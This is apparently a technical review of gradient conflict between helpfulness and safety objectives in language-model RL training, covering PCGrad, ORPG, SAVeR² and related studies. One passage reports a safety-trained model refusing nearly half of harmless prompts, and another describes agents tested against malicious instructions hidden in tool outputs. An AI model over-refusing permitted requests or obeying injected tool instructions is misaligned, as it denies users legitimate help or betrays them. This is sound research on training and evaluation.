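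MGDA is more useful for this test than for choosing how to weight a run's objectives. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* explains that the smallest gradient has the most influence on the update when the norms differ greatly. With g_r = (30, 10), MGDA puts about 98.5% of the weight on safety. When the reward gradient is much smaller, the weight shifts to reward, so a reward that has nearly converged can hold back progress on safety.

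### Where the 90-degree rule comes from

The inner product of two gradients is negative when the angle between them exceeds 90 degrees. Researchers used this angle to decide when to change an update before it became a common way to monitor one. An early example was Gradient Episodic Memory, a 2017 method for teaching a network new tasks without making it worse at old ones. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) describes the rule used by a version that needs less computation. If the gradient for the new task is within 90 degrees of the gradient for past tasks, the update goes ahead. Otherwise, the method replaces the new gradient with the closest vector at 90 degrees to the past-task gradient, which removes the part that would undo earlier learning.

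Yu and colleagues made the rule symmetric in a method called PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". When two gradients conflict, PCGrad projects each onto the plane at right angles to the other. For the reward gradient the formula is

new g_r = g_r − (g_r · g_s / ‖g_s‖²) g_s

and the safety gradient gets the same treatment with the roles reversed. In the example, g_r becomes (2.8, 1.4) and g_s becomes (−0.7, 2.1). Their sum raises reward by 9.8 and safety by 4.9 per unit step, against 9 and 4 without the projection. PCGrad intervened, but the original update was already improving both objectives.

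When g_r is ten times as long, the projection matters much more, turning a safety loss of 5 into a gain of 4.9. PCGrad applies the projection in both cases, so the share of updates it changes measures how often the gradients conflict. That share may be much larger than the share of updates in which the plain sum would have lowered safety.

Yu and colleagues write that conflicting gradients "are not detrimental on their own". They attribute poor training to conflict combined with very unequal gradient norms and high curvature. Curvature enters through the η² terms of the Taylor expansion. For the summed step (2, 3), the first-order term raises safety by 4η. Suppose the η² terms reduce it by 65η². At η = 0.01, safety still rises by 0.04 − 0.0065, or about 0.03. At η = 0.1, it falls by 0.65 − 0.4, or 0.25, although the first-order term alone predicts a rise.

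"Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning" gives conditions under which one PCGrad step reaches a lower total loss than an ordinary step. The curvature must be high enough, the step must be large enough, and the cosine must be no greater than −Φ, where Φ is the magnitude similarity. The original example fails the cosine condition because its cosine of −0.14 is far above the threshold of −0.94. The version with the longer reward gradient only just passes, since both numbers are close to −0.141. The cosine condition is stricter than requiring a negative cosine, and stricter than the condition for an ordinary step to worsen, to first order, the objective with the smaller gradient.

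*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), a later paper on the same problem, gives another reason for caution. With several tasks, PCGrad relies on projecting the gradients in a random order, which the paper takes as a sign that removing the "conflicting" part may not always be correct. With only reward and safety, there is no order to choose, but it is still unclear whether a projection was needed.

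Du and colleagues provide some evidence that the sign of the cosine can indicate real interference. They trained image classifiers on a main task and an auxiliary task, each to recognise one class of object. The cosine was higher for similar classes, such as Siberian huskies and malamutes, than for dissimilar ones, such as traffic lights and rock pythons. For the dissimilar classes, it was mostly negative, and training on both tasks gave lower accuracy than training on the main task alone.

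Du and colleagues' method drops the auxiliary gradient whenever the cosine is negative. They relied on the sign because small batches make the exact value hard to estimate. On the dissimilar pairs, the method eventually recovered the accuracy of single-task training, but it detected the conflict slowly and did not start blocking the harmful task until around step 15,000.

*Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) applies the rule to reward and safety. The method averages the two gradients when the angle between them is at most 90 degrees and averages the projected gradients when it is larger. It also sets a tolerance band around the cost limit. The update uses only the safety gradient when the cost is above the band, only the reward gradient when it is below, and both when it is within the band, so a conflict affects the update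 only when the cost is near its limit.

Gu and colleagues call their second gradient the cost gradient, but it points towards lower cost, so it corresponds to g_s. Using the gradient of the raw cost in their formula would reverse the result. In the running example, the raw cost gradient is (1, −2) and its inner product with g_r is +1, so the conflict would look like agreement.

They favour projection when the gradients are more than 90 degrees apart, partly because it makes the combined gradient longer. That reason is weak because length doesn't determine whether safety improves. With g_r = (30, 10), projection makes the averaged gradient only about 1% longer, but the predicted change in safety goes from −2.5 to +2.45.

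They also report better results than a method they attribute to Yu and colleagues. Their formula for it projects only the safety gradient, whereas Yu and colleagues' PCGrad projects both gradients, so the comparison may not have tested PCGrad. All of these experiments used simulated robots, and in some the reward was for speed and the cost was for exceeding a speed limit. The experiments are a precedent for the measurement, but they are little evidence of how often helpfulness and safety conflict in a language model.

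### Recording the gradients during training

Fang and colleagues compute full reward and safety gradients as part of their GRPO-style training method. A team that only wants to monitor a run can use the same calculation without changing the update:

1. Sample one set of responses and score each response with both the reward model and the cost model, reversing the sign of the cost.
2. Compute separate advantages for reward and safety. PPO needs a separate prediction of each score for this, while GRPO can subtract each score's group average.
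3. Build two clipped losses from the same responses and the same token probabilities. Only the advantages differ.
4. Run a backward pass (the computation that produces a gradient) for the reward loss and store the result. Clear the gradient, then do the same for the safety loss.
5. Calculate a = ‖g_r‖², b = ‖g_s‖² and c = g_r · g_s. Keep these three numbers and discard the stored gradients.

Training software returns gradients of losses, which point opposite to g_r and g_s. Reversing both signs leaves the inner product unchanged, so this doesn't matter as long as both objectives are written as losses. The same procedure works for a separate safety loss computed on its own data, which uses its own batch in step 3.

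The three numbers are enough to recover every quantity above:

| Quantity | Formula | g_r = (3, 1) | g_r = (30, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | c / √(ab) | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Reward change, plain sum | a + c | 9 | 990 |
| Safety change, plain sum | b + c | 4 | −5 |
| Break-even safety weight | −c / b | 0.2 | 2 |
| Squared norm of shortest combination | (ab − c²) / (a + b − 2c) | 2.9 | 4.8 |

The log should also include the weights used at each step. Without them, nobody can tell afterwards whether each actual update was on the safe side of the break-even value.

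The scaling of the advantages is one of several choices that can change the result. If each signal is divided by its own standard deviation, the gradient norms no longer reflect how much each signal contributes to a run that adds the scores before scaling them. Fang and colleagues centre the two sets of scores separately, then divide both by the standard deviation of their sum, which preserves the signals' relative sizes.

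A KL component shared by both gradients, as in Safe RLHF, can hide a conflict, so the KL penalty needs its own gradient. In the example, adding (0, 1) to each gradient gives (3, 2) and (−1, 3), which changes the inner product from −1 to +3. Fang and colleagues differentiate the penalty separately and add its gradient once, after combining the other two. A team can then predict the full effect on safety by taking the inner product of g_s with the whole update, including the penalty.

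Clipping can also prevent the separate reward and safety gradients from adding up to the gradient of the combined loss. Suppose a token has become 1.4 times as probable as when the policy sampled it, and clipping begins at 1.28 times. Its reward advantage is +2 and its safety advantage is −1. Adding the advantages first gives +1, and clipping removes the token from the combined gradient. With separate losses, clipping removes it from the reward gradient but leaves it in the safety gradient, because the negative advantage pushes its probability back down. Measuring on the first minibatch after sampling avoids this mismatch because no probabilities have changed yet.

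Large runs spread the parameters over many devices, and each device can calculate its share of a, b and c. The devices must add these shares together before computing the cosine. If one device held the first parameter in the example and another held the second, their local inner products would be −3 and +2, which correctly add up to −1. Averaging their local cosines of −1 and +1 would instead give 0.

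The extra memory is mainly for a second copy of the gradient, since ordinary training already stores one. For a 4-billion-parameter model at two bytes per number, that is about 8 gigabytes, or 1 gigabyte per device when split across eight. The inner products take little time compared with the second backward pass. Sener and Koltun note that a separate backward pass for each objective roughly multiplies training time by the number of objectives. The slowdown should be smaller in RLHF, because some of the training time is spent generating responses.

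Fang and colleagues report that an average step in their mathematics run took 788.9 seconds. Sampling responses took 211.1 seconds, and updating the policy, including all the gradient calculations, took 474.4. They didn't time the second backward pass separately, but if it took half the update time, it would account for about 30% of the step. A team that is only monitoring could reduce the average overhead to a few per cent by measuring every tenth step.

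*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* avoids most of the memory cost by using only the gradients of the policy's last layer. However, the full inner product is a sum over every layer. If the second parameter in the example were the last layer, its gradients would be 1 for reward and 2 for safety. The shortcut would then give an inner product of +2 and a cosine of 1, even though the gradients of the whole policy conflict.

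## What have gradient measurements found?

Fang and colleagues made the measurements closest to the Safe RLHF setting, computing the gradients of a helpfulness reward and a safety score throughout GRPO training. When they added the two gradients, they found no conflict in any update. Conflicts appeared in their better-performing runs, but only late in training, and removing them changed the final scores very little. Studies of other objectives report more conflict, though much of that evidence comes from supervised losses, without a reward model or a cost model.

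### Helpfulness and safety under GRPO

Fang and colleagues trained every parameter of Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 100 steps, roughly one pass through 50,978 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The policy wrote four responses to each prompt, and a reward model and a cost model, both built on Qwen2.5-7B, scored each one. The researchers switched off the KL penalty for this task so that a shared KL component couldn't make the gradients look more similar than they were.

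Their method, ORPG, applies the PCGrad projection when the reward and safety gradients conflict, that is, when the inner product is negative. Otherwise it balances the two gradients. In a plain sum, a reward gradient four times as long as the safety gradient has four times the influence on the direction of the update. ORPG forms a second combination in which the ratio is the square root of this one, here two to one. It mixes some of the second combination into the plain sum and rescales the result to the sum's original length. The share mixed in is a quarter of the cosine of the angle between the gradients, so the adjustment shrinks to zero as they approach a right angle.

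The adjustment is small. With norms of 4 and 1 and a cosine of 0.66, it lowers the ratio of influence from 4 to about 3.5 and turns the update by about one degree.

The researchers ran the method with and without each rule, three times per version:

| Version | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Cosine, steps 1–33 | Cosine, steps 34–66 | Cosine, steps 67–100 | Conflicts, steps 67–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
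| Plain sum | 5.193 | 6.695 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0% |
| Projection only (PCGrad) | 5.212 | 6.710 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0% |
| Balancing only | 5.563 | 6.859 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 12.5% |
| Both (ORPG) | 5.589 | 6.904 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 19.1% |

The two scores are averages over held-out prompts from Alpaca, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. No version had a conflict before step 67.

With no conflicts, no update in the plain-sum runs should have lowered either score to first order.

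The late conflicts in the other runs are easy to miss in averaged logs because the average cosine over the last 34 steps was still positive. Each batch of 512 prompts was split into four minibatches, so those steps contained 136 updates, of which about 26 (19.1%) had conflicting gradients.

The runs with conflicts ended with better scores on both objectives. This may be because a policy that has already made the improvements that suit both objectives can then improve one only at the expense of the other. In the serial-killer example, the gradients conflicted only once the response that was bad on both counts had almost disappeared. If so, a rising conflict rate can be a sign of progress. The ORPG results fit this explanation but don't test it, since the balanced runs also combined their gradients differently.

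### How much did the conflicts cost?

Balancing alone raised helpfulness by 0.370 and harmlessness by 0.164 over the plain sum. Adding projection raised them by a further 0.026 and 0.045. Projection therefore accounts for about 7% of ORPG's total gain in helpfulness and 22% of its total gain in harmlessness.

The projection-only runs had no conflicts for PCGrad to correct, so they followed the same rule as the plain sum and are not a second test of projection. The gaps of 0.019 and 0.015 between the projection-only and plain-sum rows are random variation, and they are not much smaller than the gains from projection.

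Whether those gains are real depends on how much the ORPG runs vary. Fang and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.0004 for ORPG's average helpfulness across three training runs, against 0.073 for the plain sum. A standard deviation of 0.0004 would make 0.026 a clear difference, but it is suspiciously small. On the 512 Alpaca prompts, ORPG's helpfulness had a standard deviation of 0.002 between runs, even though the policy sampled one response per prompt with some randomness. An average of 512 scores would vary that little only if the scores of repeated responses to the same prompt had a standard deviation of about 0.05 points or less. Either training had made the policy nearly deterministic, or the three runs were less independent than the paper describes.

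Other comparisons also suggest that conflict wasn't the main problem. Ordinary GRPO scored 5.107 for helpfulness and 6.411 for harmlessness, so simply summing the separate gradients accounted for more than half of ORPG's harmlessness advantage over GRPO. GDPO, which scales each reward's advantages separately, scored 5.174 and 6.435. GD²PO, which also filters out conflicting advantages, scored almost the same (5.168 and 6.458). Halving the strength of ORPG's balancing lowered helpfulness by 0.107 points and harmlessness by 0.097, more than removing projection altogether did.

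In these runs, unequal influence between compatible gradients did more damage than conflict between opposed ones. The reason such a small change in the update's direction made such a large difference is less clear. Late in training, the helpfulness advantages were 60–70% larger in the balanced runs than in the unbalanced ones, measured on a scale common to both objectives. These larger advantages may have produced the higher scores, or whatever raised the scores may also have increased the advantages.

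The ranking of the two rules doesn't hold for every pair of objectives. Fang and colleagues also trained the same starting model to solve mathematics problems correctly and briefly, with a version of the projection that protects the correctness gradient. The full method reached 66.66% accuracy. Removing balancing lowered this to 66.15%, and removing projection lowered it to 65.46%, below the 66.04% for a plain sum. Conflict seems to have mattered more when the second objective was to keep answers short.

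The choice of prompts also limits what the result shows about safety. Alpaca consists of general instructions, and the reward and cost models will rarely favour different responses to a request for a recipe or a summary. A run on adversarial prompts could show conflict much earlier. The finding that conflicts did little damage also comes from a run that stopped at 100 steps, just as conflicts were becoming common.

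### When the other objective is reasoning

In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied safety training for reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They used GRPO to train three small versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and then the full 671-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o graded the responses to harmful prompts on four qualities, including whether the reasoning recognised malicious intent and whether the reasoning and the answer were both free of harmful content. The reward for mathematics came from checking the final answer, and the reward for programming came from running the code. The safety and reasoning gradients therefore came from different prompts, and neither was the gradient of a learned helpfulness reward.

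Sun and colleagues define a per-step safety tax by comparing two updates from the same parameters:

per-step tax = reasoning score after a reasoning-only update − reasoning score after the joint update ≈ −η(g_s · g_reasoning)

This per-step tax is positive, to first order, whenever the gradients conflict. Reasoning can still improve when the tax is positive. If the reasoning gradient is (3, 1), the safety gradient is (−1, 2) and the step size is η, a reasoning-only step raises the reasoning score by 10η and the joint step raises it by 9η, so the tax is η. The researchers also define an overall safety tax, which is the fall in reasoning performance compared with the model before safety training. A run could have a positive tax at every step and still finish with an overall tax of zero.

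To remove the first-order tax, Sun and colleagues project the safety gradient and leave the reasoning gradient unchanged. In the example, the safety gradient becomes (−0.7, 2.1), and the joint step raises the reasoning score by the full 10η. The projection does not protect the safety score in the same way. If the reasoning gradient were ten times as long, the projected update would lower safety by 5.1 per unit of step size, slightly more than the 5 lost with the plain sum.

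Projection also shrinks the safety gradient, and it does so more when the conflict is stronger. At a cosine of −0.14 the gradient keeps 98% of its squared length, but at −0.9 it keeps only 19%. To avoid such large cuts, the researchers give each reasoning example i its own conflict score,

conflict score = max(0, −g_s · v_i)

where v_i is the gradient from that example alone. They then train on the examples with the lowest scores.

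A team can use the score to trace a conflict to particular examples. Suppose four examples have inner products of +3, +2, −1 and −4 with the safety gradient. Their average is zero, which suggests no conflict, but the last example has a score of 4. Dropping it would raise the average to +1.33. A team that logged the cosine only after dropping it would underestimate how much the original data conflicted with safety.

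The evidence that this protects reasoning is fairly weak. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.60% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, without the reasoning-preserving step and 93.06% with it. If the two scores are treated as independent samples, the standard error of their difference is about 1.7 points, so chance could explain much of the gap. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the model scored 32.53% without the step and 33.73% with it. Those percentages fit a test of 166 problems, where the gap would be two problems.

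Removing the step also cut the model's score on BSA, a benchmark for the safety of the reasoning itself, from 78.01 to 68.66. Projection alone can't easily explain the drop, because it removes part of the safety gradient. Example selection may have helped, or the two runs may have differed by chance.

### Why a first-order guarantee leaves a tax

The abstract of *SAVeR²* describes the tax as effectively eliminated, but the paper's own theorem promises less:

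overall tax ≤ (L/2) × the sum over all steps of η²‖update‖²

Here L is a limit on how sharply the reasoning objective can curve. Projection ensures that the first-order effect of each step on reasoning is never negative. It doesn't control second-order effects, which can accumulate over hundreds of steps. Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps would cover about the same distance and halve the bound, but the bound stays above zero for any nonzero step size.

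Reasoning and knowledge scores did fall in several places:

| Model | Test | Before safety training | After supervised warm-up | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | MATH-500 | 79.80% | 79.00% | 77.80% |
| 7B | LiveCodeBench | 39.76% | 34.94% | 33.73% |
| 14B | MMLU | 67.65% | 66.94% | 64.55% |

These losses are the worse results, and the 1.5B and 14B models improved slightly on average across five tests. The losses also have more than one cause. Before GRPO, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 100 examples of safe reasoning, without projection. Most of the 7B model's loss on LiveCodeBench happened during this warm-up. Most of the 14B model's loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, happened later, while the projection was active.

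Besides second-order effects, that later loss could come from the limits of the guarantee, which covers only the objective whose gradient is used in the projection. A reward for mathematics, programming and general reasoning questions may not protect everything that MMLU tests.

The original 7B model refused 4.67% of harmless prompts, averaged over three tests. After safety training with projection, it refused 47.67%. Adding a reward for answering harmless prompts lowered the rate to 22.33%, still far above the original. The model had become much less helpful while staying nearly as good at mathematics and programming. Rewarding correct solutions to equations doesn't train a model to answer harmless questions that look dangerous, so the cosine between safety and reasoning gradients can miss a severe loss of helpfulness.

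### Safety gradients concentrate in few directions

In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked why models become less safe when users fine-tune them on harmless data. They measured the gradients of supervised losses, without a reward model, cost model or reinforcement learning. The safety loss is the negative log-probability of a written refusal to a harmful prompt. The task losses apply the same formula to mathematics solutions, database queries and, as an extreme case, answers to harmful requests.

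A network's weights mostly sit in matrices, so the gradient for each set of weights is a matrix too. Singular value decomposition splits such a matrix into separate directions and ranks them by strength. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of each gradient's total squared strength lay in the ten strongest directions:

| Model | Safety | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85% | 45% | 35% |
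| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 88% | 48% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 90% | 32% | 40% |

With 100 directions, the Llama figures rise to 96%, 77% and 70%. The strongest safety directions were also easy to find. In Llama, those from a single safety example overlapped by more than 0.8 with those from a full batch (1 is complete overlap).

Some of this concentration may come from the data. In a single weight matrix, each token adds one direction to the gradient. Refusals such as "Sorry, I can't help you" are short and resemble one another. They would therefore produce fewer distinct directions than long, varied solutions, even if the network handled safety no differently from other tasks. A cost model scores all kinds of responses, so its gradient could be spread over more directions.

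Zhang and colleagues also tracked the cosine between the safety and task gradients while fine-tuning Llama. It was strongly negative for answers to harmful requests, as expected. For mathematics and code, it oscillated around zero and was often negative. The researchers describe the two gradients as mostly negatively correlated, but the changing sign for mathematics and code means that they did not consistently oppose each other there.

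Safety declined anyway. Llama complied with 1.5% of harmful instructions before fine-tuning, 7.6% after five passes through the mathematics data, and 14.5% after twenty. With the code data, it complied with 28.5% after five passes and 45.0% after twenty.

A weak conflict can do more damage here than in RLHF with two signals, where the safety gradient can offset the loss. These updates followed only the task gradient, so every negative inner product between the task and safety gradients meant a first-order loss of safety.

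To test whether the conflict mattered, the researchers then removed the strongest safety directions from the task gradient whenever the inner product was negative. After five passes of training on either mathematics or code, Llama complied with 0.0% of the harmful instructions. Its accuracy on mathematics was 84.7%, compared with 84.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. Removing ten directions was enough to suppress nearly all unsafe behaviour, while removing 100 or more noticeably reduced accuracy. This is good evidence that the conflicting components caused the loss of safety, at least in supervised fine-tuning.

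Mistral's results are stranger, because removing the conflicting components made the model much safer than it was at the start. It complied with 23.6% of harmful instructions at first, 29.4% after ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics, and only 1.8% when the researchers removed those components. Blocking harmful changes should only stop a model from getting worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to task updates that happened to agree with safety. If they are right, ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics pushed Mistral strongly both towards and away from safety, and the two effects mostly cancelled out.

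### Conflict in individual attention heads

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, looked for opposing pushes in different parts of the network. Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads, units that determine which earlier tokens influence the current one. The researchers compared two supervised losses, one from 500 harmful prompts that the model should refuse and one from 500 MMLU questions. For each head they calculated

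opposition = (1 − cos φ) / 2

which is 0 for gradients in the same direction, 0.5 at a right angle and 1 for opposite directions. They used only the gradients of the query weights, one of the sets of weights that belong to a head.

They also switched off each head in turn and recorded how much this changed the model's MMLU accuracy and its refusal rate. Converting the changes to percentile ranks gave each head a rank u for general ability and a rank s for safety, both between 0 and 1. The final conflict score is

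score = opposition × exp(u − s)

A head therefore scores highly if its gradients oppose each other and if it matters more for general ability than for refusals.

The name "conflict score" is a little misleading, and the score is better understood as a ranking of how risky it is to change each head. This is because the second factor, which runs from 0.37 to 2.72, can vary more than the first. A head with a cosine of +0.2 could score 1.09 if it were vital for general ability and irrelevant to refusals, while a head with a cosine of −0.8 would score only 0.33 if it were vital for refusals and irrelevant to general ability. The first head would count as high-conflict even though its two gradients are weakly aligned.

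To test the ranking, Cai and colleagues trained different quarters of the heads and froze the rest, using 10,000 examples, half harmful and half harmless. Each table cell gives average accuracy on four tests of knowledge and mathematics, followed by average resistance to harmful prompts on three safety tests. Both are percentages, and the trained models' figures are averages over three seeds.

| Heads trained | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
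|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 / 67.2 | 76.9 / 57.3 | 35.5 / 50.1 |
| All | 36.8 / 90.6 | 49.9 / 88.7 | 26.1 / 73.0 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 / 94.4 | 70.5 / 78.6 | 30.9 / 66.1 |
| Highest-scoring quarter | 56.0 / 91.8 | 54.8 / 77.3 | 19.3 / 70.2 |
| Lowest-scoring quarter | 61.3 / 92.6 | 73.3 / 81.5 | 32.5 / 65.1 |

Training the lowest-scoring heads preserved more general ability than training the highest-scoring ones in all three models. Safety was also slightly better in Llama and Qwen. In Mistral, safety was five points lower, so some of the benefit there came from trading safety for general ability.

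Some of the lost accuracy came from a change in how the models answered. In one example, a model with all its heads trained skipped the working in a simple problem about frogs and answered 66 instead of 81. In another, it gave the right answer without any working. Safety training had apparently taught it to answer briefly. This hurts accuracy on problems that need several steps, but it doesn't mean the model has lost any mathematical ability.

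The researchers repeated the experiment with PCGrad, which should help most if opposed gradients cause the damage. The gap in general ability between the lowest- and highest-scoring quarters shrank from 13.3 points to 1.6 in Mistral and from 5.3 to 2.8 in Llama, but stayed at 18.5 in Qwen. Cai and colleagues emphasise that a gap remained in every model, but its size is more informative. Gradient conflict may well explain most of the damage in Mistral, while something else must be responsible in Qwen. This is tentative because the results depend heavily on which heads are in the set. A random quarter of Qwen's heads gave an accuracy of 57.7% with PCGrad, compared with 70.5% without it.

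### How opposed components cancel

The inner product for a whole network is the sum of the inner products for its parts. Suppose a network has three heads, with these contributions to g_r · g_s:

| Head | Contribution | Effect on safety of a step along g_r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6 | Raises it |
| 2 | −5 | Lowers it |
| 3 | −1 | Lowers it |
| Whole network | 0 | No first-order change |

The global cosine is zero, as it would be for two unrelated objectives, but the gradients agree strongly in one head and conflict strongly in another.

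The global figure is still correct. If a small step along the reward gradient changes all three heads, the safety gain from the first offsets the losses from the other two, so the predicted change in safety is zero. But the breakdown by head shows a possible way to do better. Freezing heads 2 and 3 would leave a predicted safety gain of 6 per unit of step size, while giving up whatever reward those heads would have contributed. If they contributed little, the trade-off would be very favourable.

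The log should include each head's inner product and two squared norms as well as its cosine, just as it should when parameters are spread over several devices. A run that already computes both gradients needs no extra backward passes for this.

Contributions from different prompts can cancel in the same way. If nine ordinary instructions each contribute +1 to the average inner product and one dangerous request contributes −6, the average is still positive. The high cosines that Fang and colleagues found on Alpaca could hide a similar conflict. Computing the gradients separately for ordinary and dangerous prompts would show whether they do, although the dangerous group would need enough prompts to give a reliable estimate.

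### How far the supervised results carry over

A supervised refusal loss and a cost model can favour different responses. Response D to the serial-killer prompt refused but still offered help. If a cost model scored it as safe and a reward model scored it as helpful, both gradients would make it more likely. But if the training data contains only a blunt refusal, the supervised loss pushes the policy towards that text and away from D. Supervised losses may therefore show a conflict that well-trained reward and cost models would not.

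Gradient measurements that use a supervised safety loss can show a conflict between reward and safety where reinforcement learning has no safety gradient, such as when every response in a GRPO group has the same cost. This is because the supervised loss keeps pushing the policy towards the target text as long as the policy gives that text a probability below 1.

The other gradient in the comparison also differs. Zhang and colleagues and Cai and colleagues computed it on mathematics, database queries and multiple-choice questions, where safety rarely comes up, rather than on general helpfulness. Their results are therefore more relevant to whether safety training damages other skills than to whether training an assistant to please its users makes it more dangerous.

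The methods transfer to other training runs better than the specific results do. A team could apply singular value decomposition to the gradient from a cost model, or split an inner product by attention head, without changing anything else about its run. But it couldn't assume that the same ten directions or the same quarter of the heads would matter. Cai and colleagues found different patterns of conflict when they changed the domain of the calibration questions, and they warn that a map of conflicts made before training may go out of date as the model changes.

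Gradient cosines were 0.5 to 0.7 in the early and middle stages of ORPG but around zero in supervised fine-tuning, and much of this gap may come from how the gradients were computed. Fang and colleagues computed both ORPG gradients from the same responses, so the gradients differed only in the advantage attached to each response. If the reward model and the cost model both score a clear answer better than a garbled one, the gradients will share a large component. In supervised fine-tuning, the gradients came from refusals and mathematics solutions, which are different texts written for different prompts, so there is much less reason to expect their gradients to align.

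## What do the scores of sampled responses show?

If a team scores every sampled response with both the reward model and the cost model, it already has the data to check, for each prompt, whether the responses that scored well on reward also scored well on safety. This takes a few lines of code and much less compute than comparing gradients, because it needs no backward passes. But the check describes the sampled responses, not the gradients, which can agree even when the scores conflict.

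### Correlation and sign disagreement

Suppose the policy samples G responses to one prompt. Let a_i be the reward advantage of response i and b_i its safety advantage, each equal to the score minus the group's average. The correlation within the group is

ρ = Σ a_i b_i / √(Σ a_i² × Σ b_i²)

It runs from −1, when the two scores move in exactly opposite directions, to 1. Dividing each set of advantages by its standard deviation doesn't change it.

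Another measure is the share of responses on which the signs disagree, meaning that the response is above the group's average on one score and below it on the other, so a_i b_i is negative. *GD²PO* calls this share the conflict ratio and treats an advantage of exactly zero as neutral.

Here is an invented group of four:

| Response | Reward advantage | Safety advantage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: helpful but unsafe | 2 | −1 | 1 |
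| 2: safe, average helpfulness | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3: unhelpful, average safety | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 4: unhelpful, average safety | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Only response 1 has a nonzero product, so ρ = −2 / √(6 × 2), or about −0.58. The signs disagree on one response in four.

The correlation in a single group is weak evidence. If two scores are unrelated and normally distributed, their correlation in a group of four is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, so a value of −0.58 or lower occurs by chance about 21% of the time. Averaging the correlation over 512 prompts reduces its standard error from 0.58 to about 0.03.

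The conflict ratio needs a baseline too. Two unrelated scores disagree in sign on half of all responses. For normally distributed scores with correlation ρ, the expected share is arccos(ρ)/π. This is still 30% when ρ is 0.6, so the ratio can be that high even when the two signals mostly agree.

*GD²PO* trained models on Alpaca prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and response-level conflict persisted throughout training. Fang and colleagues also trained on Alpaca but found no gradient conflict in the first two-thirds of their runs. The models differed, but the findings are compatible. The two scores can be positively related overall even while a steady minority of responses do well on one and badly on the other, which may explain why the results differ.

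### What adding the scores hides

Responses 1 and 2 have the same combined advantage, so the update reinforces an unsafe helpful answer as strongly as a safe average one. The combined advantages are also uncorrelated with safety, so by Lu and Jiang's covariance law, training on this combined score would leave safety unchanged to first order, even though safety has half the nominal weight.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive the general formula. When GRPO adds several scores, the correlation between score i and the resulting advantage is

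(variance of score i + its covariances with the other scores) / (σ_i × σ_total)

where σ_i and σ_total are the standard deviations of score i and of the total. In the example, safety has a variance of 0.5 and a covariance with reward of −0.5, which cancel. Reward has a variance of 1.5, and its correlation with the combined advantage is 0.82.

The score with the larger spread dominates the combined advantage even when the two scores don't conflict. Ichihara and colleagues simulated two unrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5. By their formula, these rewards have correlations of about 0.20 and 0.98, respectively, with the combined advantage. A policy whose answers vary a lot in helpfulness but only a little in safety would therefore mostly optimise helpfulness.

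The same problem appeared in translation from English to Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. GRPO raised the readability score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.67 to 0.90, but its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model wrote easy English instead of Japanese. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, preferred the trained model to the starting model only 35.6% of the time. Standardising each reward separately before adding them raised both scores slightly, to 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy, and the judge preferred the resulting model to the starting model 68.8% of the time. The loss of accuracy under GRPO was therefore avoidable.

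GDPO uses the same separate standardisation, then rescales the sums over the whole batch. Before the rescaling, it would give responses 1 and 2 advantages of 0.22 and 1.41, so it no longer treats them alike. But the standardisation, like GRPO's scaling, discards the size of the differences in safety.

GRPO also takes larger steps on groups where the two scores conflict. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) point out in *CorrGRPO* that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total score, whose variance includes the covariances of its parts. For the four responses, this variance is 1.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. If the two scores had the same variances but were uncorrelated, it would be 2, and an advantage with the same numerator would be 29% smaller. If the scores had equal spreads and a correlation of −0.98, they would nearly cancel, and the total's standard deviation would be only a seventh of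 its value with uncorrelated scores. GRPO would scale this remainder back up to full size.

Hu and colleagues' alternative, CorrGRPO, replaces the covariances with correlations, so that a score with a large scale can't dominate the divisor. It leaves the direction of each group's update unchanged and alters only how much each prompt counts. The researchers tested it on agents that must complete a user's task while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the output of their tools. One reward was for completing the task and the other for resisting the attack. On 390 attacked cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark for such agents, Qwen2.5-3B had these results:

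| Training | Task completed | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.62% | 3.85% |
| GRPO | 66.92% | 0.00% |
| CorrGRPO | 84.36% | 1.54% |

Ordinary GRPO improved both usefulness and security, even though the two objectives may conflict. CorrGRPO completed many more tasks than GRPO, but six attacks succeeded against it, compared with none against GRPO.

### How the rest of the group affects the result

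An advantage compares a response with its group's average, so the same text can count as conflicting in one group and not in another. Suppose the policy also samples a flat refusal that scores −6 on reward and +1 on safety, on the table's scale. The group averages become −1.2 for reward and 0.2 for safety. Responses 3 and 4 are now slightly above average on reward and slightly below average on safety, so their two advantages have opposite signs. The conflict ratio rises from 25% to 80%.

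Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GPDPO*, measured this effect in a 1.7-billion-parameter model that learned to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for longer reasoning. They kept the same four responses to each of 128 prompts and enlarged the group from 4 to 64 responses. The conflict label changed for 16.19% of the fixed responses, and for 27.09% in a run with a third reward for correct formatting. With two rewards and a group size of 64, replacing the other responses in the group still changed 5.43% of labels.

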